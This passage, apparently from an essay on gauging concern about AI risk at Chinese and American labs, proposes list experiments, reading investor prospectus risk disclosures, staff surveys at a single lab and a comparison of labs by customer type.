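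An anonymous survey might reveal concern that people won't express openly, but nervous respondents may not trust it. A "list experiment" gives them more protection. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four statements plus a fifth, such as "AI could escape human control and kill very many people". If the average count is 1.8 in the first group and 2.2 in the second, about 40% agree with the fifth statement, without anyone having to say so individually.

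Investor documents are another way around limits on speech, because a company can get into trouble for leaving out a serious risk. Thorbecke reports that Anthropic disclosed existential dangers in its share sale prospectus. Zhipu and MiniMax have listed in Hong Kong (Fortune, 2026), so anyone can compare what they disclosed. But lawyers tend to list remote risks too, so a mention would be weaker evidence than an omission.

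Researchers could survey staff at a single lab, where everyone faces the same government and has access to the same models, to test whether expecting a slower AGI makes people less worried. If it does, staff who expect software to improve itself within a few years should be more worried than colleagues who expect a long wait for robots. The survey could also ask whether staff think AI will stop at roughly human level.

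Chorzempa's fast-follower explanation could be tested if the leading American labs failed to solve alignment. Anthropic has promised to warn others if it finds that the problem cannot be solved. A lab that had been relying on American solutions should then start spending much more on finding its own, while a lab that never believed in the problem would carry on as before.

The type of customer could also matter. Epoch AI studied 1,604 Chinese job advertisements and found that Zhipu focuses on selling to businesses, much as Anthropic does, while MiniMax and Moonshot are more like OpenAI. Zhipu and Anthropic have each warned more about AI than any other lab in their country, and each also has the strongest focus on business customers, who may ask harder questions about safety than consumers do. Two labs are far too few to establish a pattern, but a larger comparison would need to account for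 customer type.
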